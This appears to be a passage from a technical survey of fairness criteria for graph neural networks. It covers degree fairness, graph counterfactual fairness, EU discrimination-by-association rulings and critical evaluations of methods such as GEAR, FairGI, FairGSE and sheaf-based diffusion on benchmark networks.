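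An auditor could find the same disparity by comparing men and women with the same number of contacts. Weighting gives one figure per group without a cut-off between "many" and "few" contacts, but it can hide unequal treatment of people with few contacts. If the firm promoted every well-connected employee of both sexes and nobody else, the weighted rate would be 80% for each sex.

Some measures compare people's positions in a network without considering any decision. In *Pagerank Fairness in Networks*, Pitoura calls a network fair if two groups hold equally central positions, as measured by PageRank. *Structural Group Unfairness* (2023) compares protected groups by how isolated they are, how far apart their members are in terms of information flow, and how much control they have over that flow. These gaps could all remain even if a classifier treated everyone correctly.

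Any measure based on network position also depends on how the ties were recorded. In *Minority Representation in Network Rankings*, Shen, MacDonald and Kolaczyk (2025) examine network data that miss more ties in one group than in another. If a survey misses 10% of ties for majority students and 40% for minority students, a majority student with ten contacts appears to have nine, while a minority student with ten appears to have six. They propose ways to detect such errors and correct rankings for them, and apply these methods to a contact network from a school.

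### How advantages in ties grow

Preferential attachment is the tendency of people with many ties to gain new ones faster. Suppose two equally able colleagues start with 10 and 2 ties, and each new tie goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the number of ties that person already has. After 120 new ties, their expected totals are 110 and 22, so the expected gap between them has grown from 8 to 88.

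Software that recommends contacts can reinforce this process. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023), in *Networked Inequality*, show that a common type of GNN scores a possible tie between two members of the same social group roughly in proportion to √(dᵢ · dⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are their numbers of ties within the group. In an example from computer science, men average 3 ties and women 1.25. Two people with the men's average score 3, two with the women's average score 1.25, and a mixed pair scores 1.9, so the software recommends men more often. The formula assumes that each group is well connected internally and has few ties to other groups. In theory, GNNs that take a plain average over neighbours may not have this bias, but they also showed it in tests on real networks.

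The two versions of degree fairness can also diverge widely in link prediction. Subramonian and colleagues cite Wang and Derr, who found that tie predictions are often more accurate for low-degree nodes than for high-degree ones. Poorly connected people would seem to have the advantage if judged by accuracy, even while recommendations direct most new ties to others.

### Earned and inherited ties

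Critics of degree fairness can object that having few contacts is not a protected characteristic like race or sex. People can change how many contacts they have. In jobs such as sales, contacts can also be part of a person's qualifications, so an employer who ignored them would be ignoring merit.

Links bring visitors to a web page, so well-linked pages do tend to get more traffic. Degree statistical parity would require a model to predict otherwise, which is a strong objection to it. Liu and colleagues say they want people of comparable competence to receive similar outcomes. That aim is closer to degree equal opportunity, although their training penalty enforces parity.

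The objection that people could have made more contacts has little force against equal accuracy, because a correct assessment isn't a reward for making them. An applicant who would repay a loan has the same claim to be recognised as creditworthy whether they have two ties or twenty. *Fairness across Network Positions in Cyberbullying Detection Algorithms* applies equal opportunity to people at the centre and the edge of a network, which means detecting the same share of bullying in both groups.

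Defenders of parity can reply that ties are a form of social capital that people partly inherit. Liu and colleagues argue that newcomers are at a disadvantage whatever their own qualities, while established people gain ties passively. Their example is a basketball player who earns more than an equally good player because he has a larger following. Referral hiring passes on the effects of past exclusion, and preferential attachment can make a lucky early advantage last.

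A tie is poor evidence of effort, but that doesn't establish how many ties people earned. An employer could control for one source of unearned advantage, length of service, by comparing only people who joined in the same year. If the remaining differences follow sex or race, attribute-based criteria will often detect them too. If the differences don't follow sex or race, parity would treat a colleague who had no chance to make contacts the same as one who never tried.

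Equal accuracy doesn't always benefit the people it is meant to help. In their 2024 work on degree bias, Subramonian and colleagues warn that making a surveillance system more accurate for people with few ties further violates their privacy.

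## When a neighbour's protected attribute affects the decision

Degree fairness concerns how many contacts people have, but who those contacts are can also matter. A bank that never records an applicant's race can infer it from the applicant's friends, or refuse the applicant because of the friends' race. Graph counterfactual fairness prohibits both. EU law also prohibits some of this conduct as discrimination by association.

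### Recovering a deleted attribute

Suppose a network has two equal groups, and each of a person's neighbours belongs to that person's group with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A bank deletes an applicant's own group from its data but keeps the groups of five neighbours. It guesses that the applicant belongs to the group with the most neighbours. The guess is right if at least three of the five share the applicant's group:

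- Exactly three: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- All five: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

The total is 0.942, so the bank recovers the deleted attribute 94% of the time. It is right 99.9% of the time when the neighbours all belong to one group, and 80% of the time when they split three to two. As with noisy signals from contacts, the 94% figure depends on each neighbour being an independent signal. If the five neighbours always belonged to the same group as one another, the bank would be right only 80% of the time.

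A graph neural network can do something similar without data on the neighbours' groups if the neighbours' other features, such as income or postcode, differ between groups.

Ties in some real networks reveal even more than in this example. Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, examined Pokec-n, another part of the Slovak social network Pokec, where the protected attribute is region. The average user has 16.53 ties, only 0.73 of them to someone from the other region. About 69% of users have no such tie.

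### Ordinary counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for a person with features x and protected attribute s, and for every outcome y and every other value s′,

P(Ŷ_{S←s} = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s′} = y | X = x, S = s).

The subscript S←s′ marks the prediction the person would have received if S had been s′. Computing it requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable influences the others. Suppose employers discriminate, so people in group A earn 50 and equally able people in group B earn 40. A bank that lends to anyone earning more than 45 ignores group membership but still violates counterfactual fairness. An applicant from group A who gets a loan would have earned 40 in group B, and the bank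 would have refused.

Changing only the applicant's group label would not reveal the effect of a neighbour's protected attribute. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that without connections between features, counterfactual fairness would be indistinguishable from individual fairness.

According to the survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023), researchers wanted a causal criterion for networks because criteria based on correlations, such as demographic parity, can miss Simpson's paradox. In this paradox, a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

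### The graph version

Early methods for networks changed a person's own attribute and left everything else as it was. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this leaves out two influences. The race of an applicant's contacts can affect the prediction, and a person's race can affect both their other features and whom they know. Their definition therefore varies everyone's attribute at once:

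P((Z_i)_{S←s′} | X, A) = P((Z_i)_{S←s″} | X, A)

Here S lists the protected attributes of all n people, and s′ and s″ are any two ways of assigning them. X contains the features, and A contains the ties. Z_i is the list of numbers the model calculates for person i and uses to make the prediction.

Suppose a second bank lends to applicants whose contacts earn more than 45 on average. One applicant from group A has four contacts in group A and one in group B:

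| Imagined change | Contacts' average income | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | yes |
| Applicant in group B, with the same contacts | 48 | yes |
| Applicant in group B, with one contact in group A and four in B | 42 | no |
| All five contacts in group B | 40 | no |

This bank would pass a test that holds the ties and the contacts' attributes fixed, but it fails the graph version of the test on both of the last two rows.

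The definition is very strict. Even the six-person office has 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments of sex, and the model's output for Ada would have to be the same under all of them, including the one in which everybody is a man.

### Training on imagined neighbourhoods

Ma and colleagues' system, GEAR, approximates this requirement in three steps:

1. For each person, it selects the 20 people (including that person) who matter most to them in the network, and ignores everyone else.
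2. It learns to compress each of these small networks into numbers and to rebuild the features and ties from those numbers and the protected attributes. A second model tries to guess the neighbourhood's group composition from the numbers alone, and the first learns to make that guess fail. GEAR can then change an attribute and rebuild the network to see what else would change. It does this once for the person's own attribute and twice for randomly reassigned attributes of the neighbours.
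3. It trains a GNN to predict outcomes, with a penalty when its output for a person differs between the real network and the imagined ones.

The main experiment used one artificial network of 2,000 people and two networks built from real records: Bail, with 18,876 defendants, and Credit, with 30,000 bank customers. The protected attribute is race in Bail and age in Credit. Ma and colleagues assigned the protected attribute to nobody, to half the people and to everyone, and recorded how many predictions changed. NIFTY is an earlier method that switches only the attribute itself.

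| | Artificial, accuracy | Artificial, changed | Bail, accuracy | Bail, changed | Credit, accuracy | Credit, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN | 71.2% | 17.2% | 85.4% | 8.8% | 73.9% | 6.2% |
| NIFTY | 66.4% | 14.7% | 82.3% | 1.3% | 75.1% | 0.4% |
| GEAR without imagined networks | 72.9% | 1.2% | 86.0% | 2.7% | 75.3% | 2.8% |
| GEAR | 71.8% | 0.2% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 75.5% | 0.1% |

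GEAR had the fewest changed predictions on every network, with little or no loss of accuracy. However, more than half of the improvement over the ordinary GNN appeared before any counterfactual training (third row). That part may come from limiting each prediction to 20 people.

The artificial network was also an easy test of whether fairness reduces accuracy, because its true outcomes depend only slightly on the neighbours' attributes. The neighbours can shift a person's underlying score by at most 0.5, while other influences typically vary by about 7 if their weights follow a standard normal distribution. The neighbours' attributes could decide the outcome for at most about 3% of people, so a model that ignores them loses almost no accuracy.

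A different weakness of the other two networks is that their ties are not social. The ties connect defendants with similar criminal records and demographics, or customers with similar spending and payment patterns. In Bail, 52% of ties are between people of the same race. With two groups, random mixing would give at least 50%, so these ties reveal little about race.

Nobody knows the true counterfactuals for real people, so Ma and colleagues generated them from a simple model. It shifts each person's features by the average difference between the groups, then redraws the ties with a probability that depends on how similar two people are and whether they share a group. The published formula gives any two people from different groups at least a 27% chance of a tie, but only about 0.03% of all pairs in the Credit dataset have one, so the experiment probably included a further step that the paper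 doesn't describe. Ma and colleagues say that other causal models gave generally consistent results, but they don't report those results.

### Newer counterfactual methods

Wo and colleagues criticise counterfactuals like GEAR's as unrealistic, because the people in them don't exist. An alternative is to search the data for a real person to use as the counterfactual. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (2023) introduced one such method, CAF, for two-valued attributes and networks that don't change. *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification* (2025) also retrieves real people, but uses them as evidence about a classifier's behaviour rather than to make it fair.

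Wo and colleagues' own system, Fair-ICD, replaces one person in each same-group tie with the most similar person from the other group. On Pokec-n, this raised the average number of ties across regions from 0.73 to 8.13. A GNN trained with the help of the altered network had a demographic parity gap of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary GNN, and accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.1%. They measured only group fairness, so the results don't show whether the decision about a person would stay the same if that person's group changed.

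A real person with similar features also may not be the right counterfactual. In the income example, an applicant from group A who earns 50 would have earned 40 in group B. The closest match in group B is someone who earns 50 but would have earned 60 in group A. Comparing these two applicants tests whether people with equal incomes get equal treatment, which is individual fairness, but misses the harm done by group B's lower pay.

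Two methods from 2026 deal with changes in the ties themselves. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) covers models that generate artificial networks. Its method estimates whether each tie would still exist if homophily by the protected attribute were different, and trains the generator on both the real and the counterfactual ties.

*COPF* (2026) deals with networks that evolve, which CAF could not handle. It considers possible ties at a given moment and assumes that one pair's outcome can depend only on pairs within a fixed number of steps and a fixed number of recent rounds. Its estimate is also narrower than that of Ma and colleagues, since it covers the effect of changing one pair's treatment but not of an arbitrary change to everyone's.

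GEAR's test does not distinguish between a loan approval that becomes a refusal and a refusal that becomes an approval. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes separate rates for positive and negative switches, which would show whether changing people's group mostly helps or harms them. The "graph" in its title is a diagram of causes, not a social network.

### What the methods assume about ties

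GEAR assumes that nothing else in its causal model influences the protected attribute. This assumption is reasonable for race but less so for region or religion, because people move to be near friends and sometimes adopt their friends' beliefs. The model that generates the test data draws each tie independently, so having a friend in common does not make two people more likely to form a tie.

The most important assumption concerns why people in the same group know each other. Suppose that 80% of ties are within groups. People may choose friends from their own group, or they may befriend whoever lives nearby, with the groups living apart because of where their grandparents were able to buy homes. Both explanations fit the same network, but they imply different decisions by the second bank. If people choose friends by group, the applicant would have had mostly group B contacts had they belonged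 to group B, and the bank would have refused the loan. If friendship depends on address, and changing the applicant's group would not change their address, the contacts and the decision would stay the same.

No network snapshot can settle this, because nobody can observe the same person growing up in another group. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) addresses the general problem by calculating the range of answers that fit the data instead of a single figure, which is called partial identification. Under the two explanations, the average income of this applicant's contacts is 42 or 48. The bank's limit of 45 falls between those figures, so an auditor could not tell from the data whether the bank is fair.

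### Discrimination by association

Courts have considered cases in which people were harmed because of someone else's protected attribute, without modelling how the two people came to be connected. In *S. Coleman v Attridge Law and Steve Law* (2008), the European Court of Justice considered a claim by a legal secretary in London. Ms Coleman was not disabled but was the main carer of her disabled son. She said her employer had refused her the flexible hours it gave to parents of non-disabled children, and had called her lazy when she asked for time off.

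Four governments argued that the EU directive on equality at work protected only people with a disability of their own. The Court disagreed, because the directive prohibits discrimination on grounds such as disability, whoever suffers it. The ruling was in favour of Ms Coleman herself, not her son, and covered both direct discrimination and harassment. The Court ruled only on the law and took her account of the facts as given, so the London tribunal still had to establish whether that account was true.

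*CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015) extended this reasoning to ethnicity and to a whole district. Anelia Nikolova, who told the Court that she was not Roma, ran a grocer's shop in a mainly Roma part of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The electricity company had put every meter there six to seven metres up on pylons, where customers could hardly read them. In other districts, it placed them at 1.70 metres.

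The Court held that the EU directive on racial equality protected her anyway, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. If the company had raised the meters for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin, that was direct discrimination. If not, it was indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. The Court doubted that the company could, but left the final decision to a court in Sofia.

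That court never had to decide. The company agreed to change the meters first, according to *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*, an account by the Open Society Justice Initiative, which represented her. In February 2016 it began installing accessible meters for more than 900 households, including hers. Her claim therefore also helped many Roma people, though she was not Roma herself.

In *G.L. v AB SpA* (2025), the Court extended protection by association to indirect disability discrimination. The claimant, a station operator in Italy, had asked for fixed hours to care for a disabled son. The Court also held that employers must make reasonable adjustments for such a parent.

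### A majority applicant with minority contacts

Suppose 8,000 people from a majority group and 2,000 from a minority group apply for loans. Each applicant has five contacts. On average, 95% of the majority's contacts and 80% of the minority's belong to their own group. The bank refuses anyone with three or more minority contacts. If the groups of an applicant's contacts are independent of one another, as in the first example, the bank refuses about 1,884 minority applicants and 9 majority applicants.

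A demographic parity test can reveal how the bank treats minority applicants, but not how it treats the nine applicants it refused because of whom they know. The bank could equalise approval rates by approving nearly all minority applicants and still refuse these nine. Graph counterfactual fairness rules out their refusals, because each of them would have got a loan if their contacts had belonged to the majority.

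EU law probably protects them too. The racial equality directive covers goods and services available to the public, which appears to include loans. None of the three cases concerned friends on a social network, but the court in *CHEZ* did not require a personal relationship. If the bank counts minority contacts because of their ethnicity, the nine are in much the same position as Ms Nikolova, and the refusals are direct discrimination.

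The law and the metric differ more when the bank's rule is neutral on its face. Suppose it refuses applicants whose contacts often default, and minority contacts default more often because discrimination has left them poorer. The metric counts this as unfair however well the rule predicts repayment, but the law lets the bank defend the rule as a necessary and proportionate way to avoid losses. The bank would need evidence, because the Court did not accept that meter tampering in Roma districts was "common knowledge". It would also have to explain why the applicant's own repayment record wasn't enough. The Court doubted the electricity company's case partly because most residents had done nothing wrong and were not responsible for what others did, and the same is true of an applicant whose contacts have defaulted.

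If minority contacts default no more often than anyone else, neither protection is likely to help an applicant who was refused because of their friends' debts. The objection to judging people by their contacts still applies, but it no longer involves a protected attribute.

The law also handles uncertainty about causes differently from the metric, which requires an estimate of what would have happened under different circumstances. A claimant needs only facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. In *CHEZ*, such facts included the company's choice of only Roma districts and its statements in other cases that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering. A rejected applicant will rarely have facts like these about a bank's model, but an auditor could obtain them. If the model uses the contacts' ethnicity directly, the auditor can change those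 entries and see whether refusals become approvals, without having to explain how the applicant came to have those contacts.

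## What relational fairness costs in accuracy and group parity

Every fairness criterion rules out some classifiers, possibly including the most accurate one. The size of any loss in accuracy depends mainly on how much the groups differ and whether the records used to measure accuracy are correct.

### The price of parity

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay, and the bank has a perfect classifier. Demographic parity requires the same number of loans for each sex. If the bank grants 50 to each, it refuses 10 men who would repay and lends to 10 women who would default. These 20 errors in 200 decisions lower accuracy by 10 percentage points. Granting 40 or 60 loans to each sex also produces 20 errors, and no other equal number produces fewer.

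In general, the smallest possible loss for a perfect classifier is the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the difference between the groups' true rates. The formula is the same for groups defined by ties. These examples all use true rates of 60% and 40%:

| Groups | Share of the smaller group | Minimum loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 50% | 10 points |
| People with many contacts and people with few | 50% | 10 points |
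| Students outside top-ranked institutes and students at them | 40% | 8 points |
| The best-connected fifth of employees and everyone else | 20% | 4 points |

The loss is smaller in the last row because the most accurate solution changes decisions only in the smaller group. In a firm of 1,000 employees, for example, 120 of the 200 best-connected might deserve promotion. To match the 40% rate among the others, the firm passes over 40 of those 120. This lowers overall accuracy by 4 percentage points and accuracy for the best-connected group by 20.

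Real classifiers usually lose less accuracy, because many of their predictions are uncertain. Refusing ten applicants who each have a 55% chance of repaying adds only one error on average, because it wrongly rejects 5.5 who would have repaid but avoids 4.5 defaults. Equal opportunity and equalized odds do not reduce a perfect classifier's accuracy.

Individual fairness on graphs reduces accuracy most when people who are close in the network often deserve different outcomes. Suppose 1,000 people form 500 pairs. The two people in each pair have identical contacts, so the rule requires the same decision for both. If in 75 of the pairs only one person deserves a favourable decision, the rule causes at least 75 errors, or 7.5% of all decisions.

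### When the records are wrong

These calculations treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Suppose instead that 60 of the men and 60 of the women would repay, but the bank's records wrongly list 20 of those women as bad risks. A classifier that reproduces the records grants 60 loans to men and 40 to women. To reach parity, the bank could lend to 20 more women:

| Policy | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
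|---|---|---|
| Follow the records | 100% | 90% |
| Add the 20 women listed wrongly | 90% | 100% |
| Add 20 of the refused women at random | 90% | 87% |

One parity policy gains 10 points of true accuracy and the other loses about 3, but an evaluation based on the records would show a 10-point loss for both. Parity improves true accuracy here only if more than half of the added women would repay, so correcting biased records still requires some way of finding the people whose records are wrong. This kind of correction may have helped FairPSL rank authors more accurately under its constraint in two of three artificial datasets. Where a test has no true outcome, as in the relabelling of political blogs, nobody can calculate the loss of accuracy.

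### GUIDE and FairGI

Early methods for graphs usually addressed either group fairness or individual fairness. GUIDE (2022) partly combined them by equalising the level of individual fairness across groups. Suppose a model gives similar women very different outputs but gives similar men nearly the same output. GUIDE is designed to close that gap, but it does not require women and men to receive favourable decisions at the same rate.

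Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Fairness Divide*, tried to achieve both kinds of fairness with a system called FairGI. Its training penalises three things besides wrong predictions:

- Different outputs for similar people in the same group. FairGI ignores similar pairs from different groups, because treating them alike can conflict with parity.
- Outputs that let a second model guess the protected attribute, much as in GEAR. FairGI applies this penalty once for everyone and once for people who merit a favourable decision, to cover both demographic parity and equal opportunity.
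- Correlation between the protected attribute and the decisions, again measured both for everyone and for those who merit a favourable one.

The tests included Pokec-n and a network of NBA basketball players, where the protected attribute is nationality. FairGNN, one of the rivals, also trains against a model that guesses the protected attribute, but aims only at demographic parity. The parity gap is in percentage points, and the Laplacian bias is InFoRM's measure of individual unfairness:

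| | Pokec-n, accuracy | Pokec-n, parity gap | Pokec-n, Laplacian bias | NBA, accuracy | NBA, parity gap | NBA, Laplacian bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 2.2 ± 0.6 | 900 ± 13 | 69.1 ± 2.0% | 17.1 ± 7.1 | 17.9 ± 1.7 |
| InFoRM | 68.8 ± 0.4% | 1.8 ± 0.7 | 238 ± 8 | 68.7 ± 2.8% | 16.6 ± 5.6 | 18.8 ± 5.2 |
| GUIDE | 69.5 ± 0.04% | 3.0 ± 0.1 | 102 ± 0.3 | 63.3 ± 2.9% | 13.9 ± 5.1 | 19.8 ± 10.8 |
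| FairGNN | 69.9 ± 0.3% | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 192 ± 142 | 73.0 ± 2.1% | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 23.7 |
| FairGI | 68.9 ± 0.6% | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 67 ± 14 | 73.1 ± 1.8% | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 0.08 ± 0.07 |

GUIDE shows that improving individual fairness does not by itself produce group parity. On Pokec-n, it cut the Laplacian bias by 89% without narrowing the parity gap. On a network of credit card customers, it cut the bias from 39.1 to 1.9, but the parity gap stayed at about 14 points and accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.0%. On the NBA dataset, accuracy fell by about 6 points, and neither individual fairness nor group parity improved by more than the noise.

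FairGI had the lowest parity gap and Laplacian bias on all three networks. Its parity advantage over FairGNN is within the noise on Pokec-n and the credit network, where the gaps were 3.8 ± 0.2 and 3.9 ± 0.1. The improvement in individual fairness is much larger, but part of it could come from less confident outputs. If a model gives two similar people chances of 53% and 47% instead of 90% and 10%, the decisions stay the same and the measured bias falls by a factor of 178.

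The average parity gap of 0.4 points on NBA is suspiciously small. The network has only 403 players, about a quarter of them in the smaller nationality group. Even if a model ignored nationality, chance would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points over all 403 players, and a larger one in a smaller test set. The small average suggests that the researchers chose the model's settings partly by looking at the gap they then reported.

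### Parity by accepting everyone

About 78% of the customers in the credit card data did not default, so a model that predicted repayment for everyone would be right about 78% of the time, compared with 74.1% for FairGI, the most accurate method in that test. It would also pass nearly every fairness test. Both groups would have acceptance and true positive rates of 100%, so demographic parity and equal opportunity would hold exactly. Individual fairness and degree statistical parity would hold too.

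Some fairness-aware methods come close to doing this. In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that several of them had extremely high false positive rates on the credit card data, and that FairSIN's was close to 100%. They say this means that FairSIN labels nearly every customer a defaulter, but they also warn that such models classify customers with poor credit as reliable. The second description is more plausible, because labelling everyone a defaulter would give an accuracy of only about 22%. A bank using such a model would lend to almost everyone, and it could not detect the problem from the model's accuracy or parity gap.

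Ye and colleagues' own method, FairGSE, changes the weights of existing ties to increase structural entropy, which is high when people in the same group have similar total tie weights and much of the weight is on ties between groups. A GNN trained on the reweighted network mixes information from both groups more evenly. Another part of the training keeps the new network close to the original. Ye and colleagues report a false positive rate 39% lower than that of leading fairness-aware methods, with a comparable improvement in fairness. That is useful but may not be enough, since a 39% reduction from a rate of 100% would leave 61%.

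FairGSE also comes with a theorem that is meant to limit the false positive rate of any classifier trained on the network's outputs. At maximum entropy the limit is r/(1 + r), where r is the share of people who do not merit a favourable decision. This gives a limit of about 18% for the credit card data. The theorem cannot be true for every classifier, because one that accepts everyone has a false positive rate of 100% on any network. The case for FairGSE therefore rests on its experiments.

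### Building a graph to make decisions fairer

Two papers from 2026 use sheaves, a tool from topology. A sheaf on a network gives each person a list of numbers and puts a matrix at each end of each tie. Two neighbours agree if their lists match after each is multiplied by the matrix at its end of the tie, so the lists can differ. For example, if each list is a single number and the matrices are 1 and 2, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 agree because both become 0.8. Sheaf diffusion repeatedly adjusts the lists to reduce disagreement. When every matrix is the identity, this is ordinary smoothing along ties.

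In January, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) applied this to data without ties in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*. They scored people by logistic regression, then built graphs and smoothed the scores along them. One graph connects each person to those with the most similar features, for individual fairness. Another adds an artificial node for each protected group and connects it to all the group's members and to the other group's node, to bring the groups' average scores closer.

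Smoothing on the second graph has to stop early. On a connected graph with ordinary smoothing, disagreement disappears completely only when everyone has the same score, which makes the groups' averages equal but the scores useless. In 100 simulations, the second graph lowered median accuracy by about 13% and had the worst parity gap of all the graphs tested, although it was meant to improve parity.

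The graph of similar people did better, at least on one of three real datasets. Inconsistency here is the average difference between a person's prediction and those for the five people with the most similar features, so lower is better:

| | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Parity gap, before | Parity gap, after | Inconsistency, before | Inconsistency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (age) | 79.3 ± 0.7% | 77.6 ± 1.3% | 26.3 ± 2.9 | 13.1 ± 3.8 | 34.9 ± 1.6 | 30.4 ± 1.9 |
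| COMPAS (race) | 95.5 ± 0.2% | 95.0 ± 0.3% | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 10.6 ± 0.7 | 6.2 ± 0.2 | 6.0 ± 0.2 |
| Adult incomes (sex) | 80.5 ± 0.5% | 80.9 ± 0.2% | 6.6 ± 1.0 | 14.1 ± 0.4 | 7.3 ± 0.3 | 16.8 ± 0.2 |

On German credit, the method halved the parity gap, and accuracy fell by barely more than the noise. On COMPAS, the changes in both kinds of fairness were within the noise. On Adult, both kinds of fairness became much worse.

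Readers can't see this in the paper's summary, which presents the figures for German credit alone, −13.2 points in the parity gap and −4.5 in inconsistency, as average changes "for all datasets". The averages over the three datasets are −1.7 and +1.6. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues conclude that graphs of similar people are among the best options for both kinds of fairness, but their results support this on only one dataset.

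The group-node graph reduced the parity gap on Adult from 6.6 to 1.7 ± 2.0 points, but accuracy fell to 73.4%. Three-quarters of the people in that dataset have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been slightly more accurate and left no parity gap. Combining the two graphs, which should in theory satisfy both criteria, left the parity gap on German credit at 27.2 ± 4.1 points, no better than before.

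### Removing the group difference from a GNN

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, June 2026) uses a GNN that learns the matrices of the sheaf from data. Diffusion removes differences between neighbours quickly but differences between clusters slowly. If the clusters coincide with protected groups, the difference between the groups lasts longest, and the new methods speed up its removal.

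The simplest one subtracts part of the group difference at each step. In the earlier loan example, where the average scores were 0.56 in group A and 0.44 in group B, removing the whole difference lowers every score in group A by 0.06 and raises every score in group B by 0.06, so both averages become 0.50. Unlike smoothing along ties, this preserves the differences within each group. But nobody's score crosses the bank's limit of 0.5, so the bank still makes six loans in group A and four in group B. According to the paper, its guarantees cover probabilities and not final yes/no decisions.

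A second method, the spectral filter, looks for slowly fading patterns in the network that line up with the protected groups, and makes them fade faster. In the version below it had the best average balance of accuracy and parity among the new methods. The table compares it with the same GNN without a correction and with reweighting, an older method that ignores ties and gives some training examples more influence than others. The figures come from a final test, and the margins are standard deviations from five earlier training runs:

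| | Accuracy, GNN | Accuracy, filter | Accuracy, reweighting | Parity gap, GNN | Parity gap, filter | Parity gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 60.4 ± 2.4% | 75.3 ± 3.3% | 64.4 ± 5.3% | 7.3 ± 9.1 | 3.9 ± 2.4 | 5.0 ± 6.5 |
| Pokec-n | 69.8 ± 1.2% | 68.1 ± 6.0% | 70.3 ± 1.2% | 9.3 ± 3.3 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 0.3 ± 1.2 |
| Pokec-z | 67.7 ± 0.8% | 68.9 ± 0.5% | 71.1 ± 1.3% | 2.7 ± 4.3 | 2.9 ± 2.9 | 0.3 ± 2.2 |
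| German credit | 28.8 ± 3.0% | 72.4 ± 5.5% | 76.8 ± 1.6% | 0.0 ± 8.1 | 1.4 ± 7.3 | 9.2 ± 3.2 |
| COMPAS | 65.8 ± 2.1% | 66.2 ± 2.5% | 69.0 ± 2.2% | 37.8 ± 2.3 | 14.7 ± 3.1 | 11.3 ± 3.3 |

On average, the filter raised accuracy from 58.5% to 70.2% and nearly halved the parity gap, from 11.4 to 6.0 points. Almost three-quarters of the accuracy gain comes from the German credit dataset, where the uncorrected GNN gave everyone the rarer label and was wrong about 71% of people. The rest comes from the NBA dataset, where the filter classified 15 more of the roughly 100 test players correctly. The paper's margins beside its averages don't help in judging these gains, because they measure variation between datasets, not between runs.

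COMPAS was the only dataset on which the filter reduced the parity gap by clearly more than the noise. Accuracy did not fall, but the paper's measure of unequal error rates rose from 1.9 ± 2.2 to 9.2 ± 2.0. Individual fairness, measured as the share of agreement between each person's decision and those for the ten people with the most similar features, fell only slightly, from 97.0% to 95.1%. On NBA, where the filter improved accuracy, this agreement fell from 79.7% to 67.9%.

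On German credit, most of the graph-based methods gave everyone, or almost everyone, the same label, so their parity gaps near 0 and agreement near 100% are meaningless. Model selection allowed this because it picked the most accurate model with a parity gap under 20 points. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues base that limit on the American 80% rule, but the rule concerns the ratio of two acceptance rates. Rates of 30% and 11% would meet the 20-point limit even though the second is little more than a third of the first.

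Reweighting did about as well as the filter on average, with an accuracy of 70.3% and a parity gap of 5.2 points. On both Pokec networks, it was more accurate than the filter and had almost no parity gap, although some of these differences are within the noise. Because reweighting gives about the same result without using the ties, a more complicated correction to a GNN is hard to justify.

### Where the ties come from

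Many of the standard test networks contain no social ties. In the June paper, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues connected each person in the German credit and COMPAS data to the ten people with the most similar features. The Bail and Credit networks used to test GEAR also connect people with similar records. Two bank customers with the same income and payment history may never have met, so results on these networks provide little evidence about friendship, referrals or supervision.

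Such networks can also make individual fairness look easier to achieve than it is. If researchers connect people with similar features and smooth outputs along those connections, then test whether people with similar features get similar outputs, they are testing nearly the same pairs of people whose outputs they smoothed.

The June paper reports how often tied people share an outcome or a protected group. Comparing these figures with what random ties would give shows how much the ties reveal:

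| | Source of the ties | Same outcome | By chance | Same protected group | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | Twitter interactions | 51% | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| Pokec-n | Online social network | 59% | 51% | 95% | 55% |
| Pokec-z | Online social network | 59% | 50% | 96% | 54% |
| German credit | Similar features | 60% | 58% | 75% | 75% |
| COMPAS | Similar features | 89% | 50% | 85% | 50% |

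In the German credit network, ties predict almost nothing about the outcome or the protected group, so the network can't be used to test whether a method removes bias that comes from ties. In the Pokec networks, ties strongly predict region, the protected attribute, but only weakly predict the outcome, a person's field of work. Using the ties can therefore make a GNN much less fair and only slightly more accurate, which may be why reweighting did so well.

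On COMPAS, copying the recorded outcome of a random neighbour would be right about 89% of the time, but the best model in the June tests reached only 70%. The ties therefore contain information that the models did not get from the features, and the outcome itself may have been used to calculate who is similar. The January paper's models predicted reoffending on COMPAS with about 95% accuracy, compared with 59–70% for most models in June, which suggests that one of their features also came close to revealing the outcome.

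*Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024) criticizes such data more broadly. It found that the ties in many of these datasets carry little useful information, and that a basic neural network without access to them can beat GNNs on both accuracy and fairness. Its replacement datasets include new real networks and artificial ones in which researchers can set the amount of bias. FairGI, FairGSE and the January and June papers did not use these replacements.

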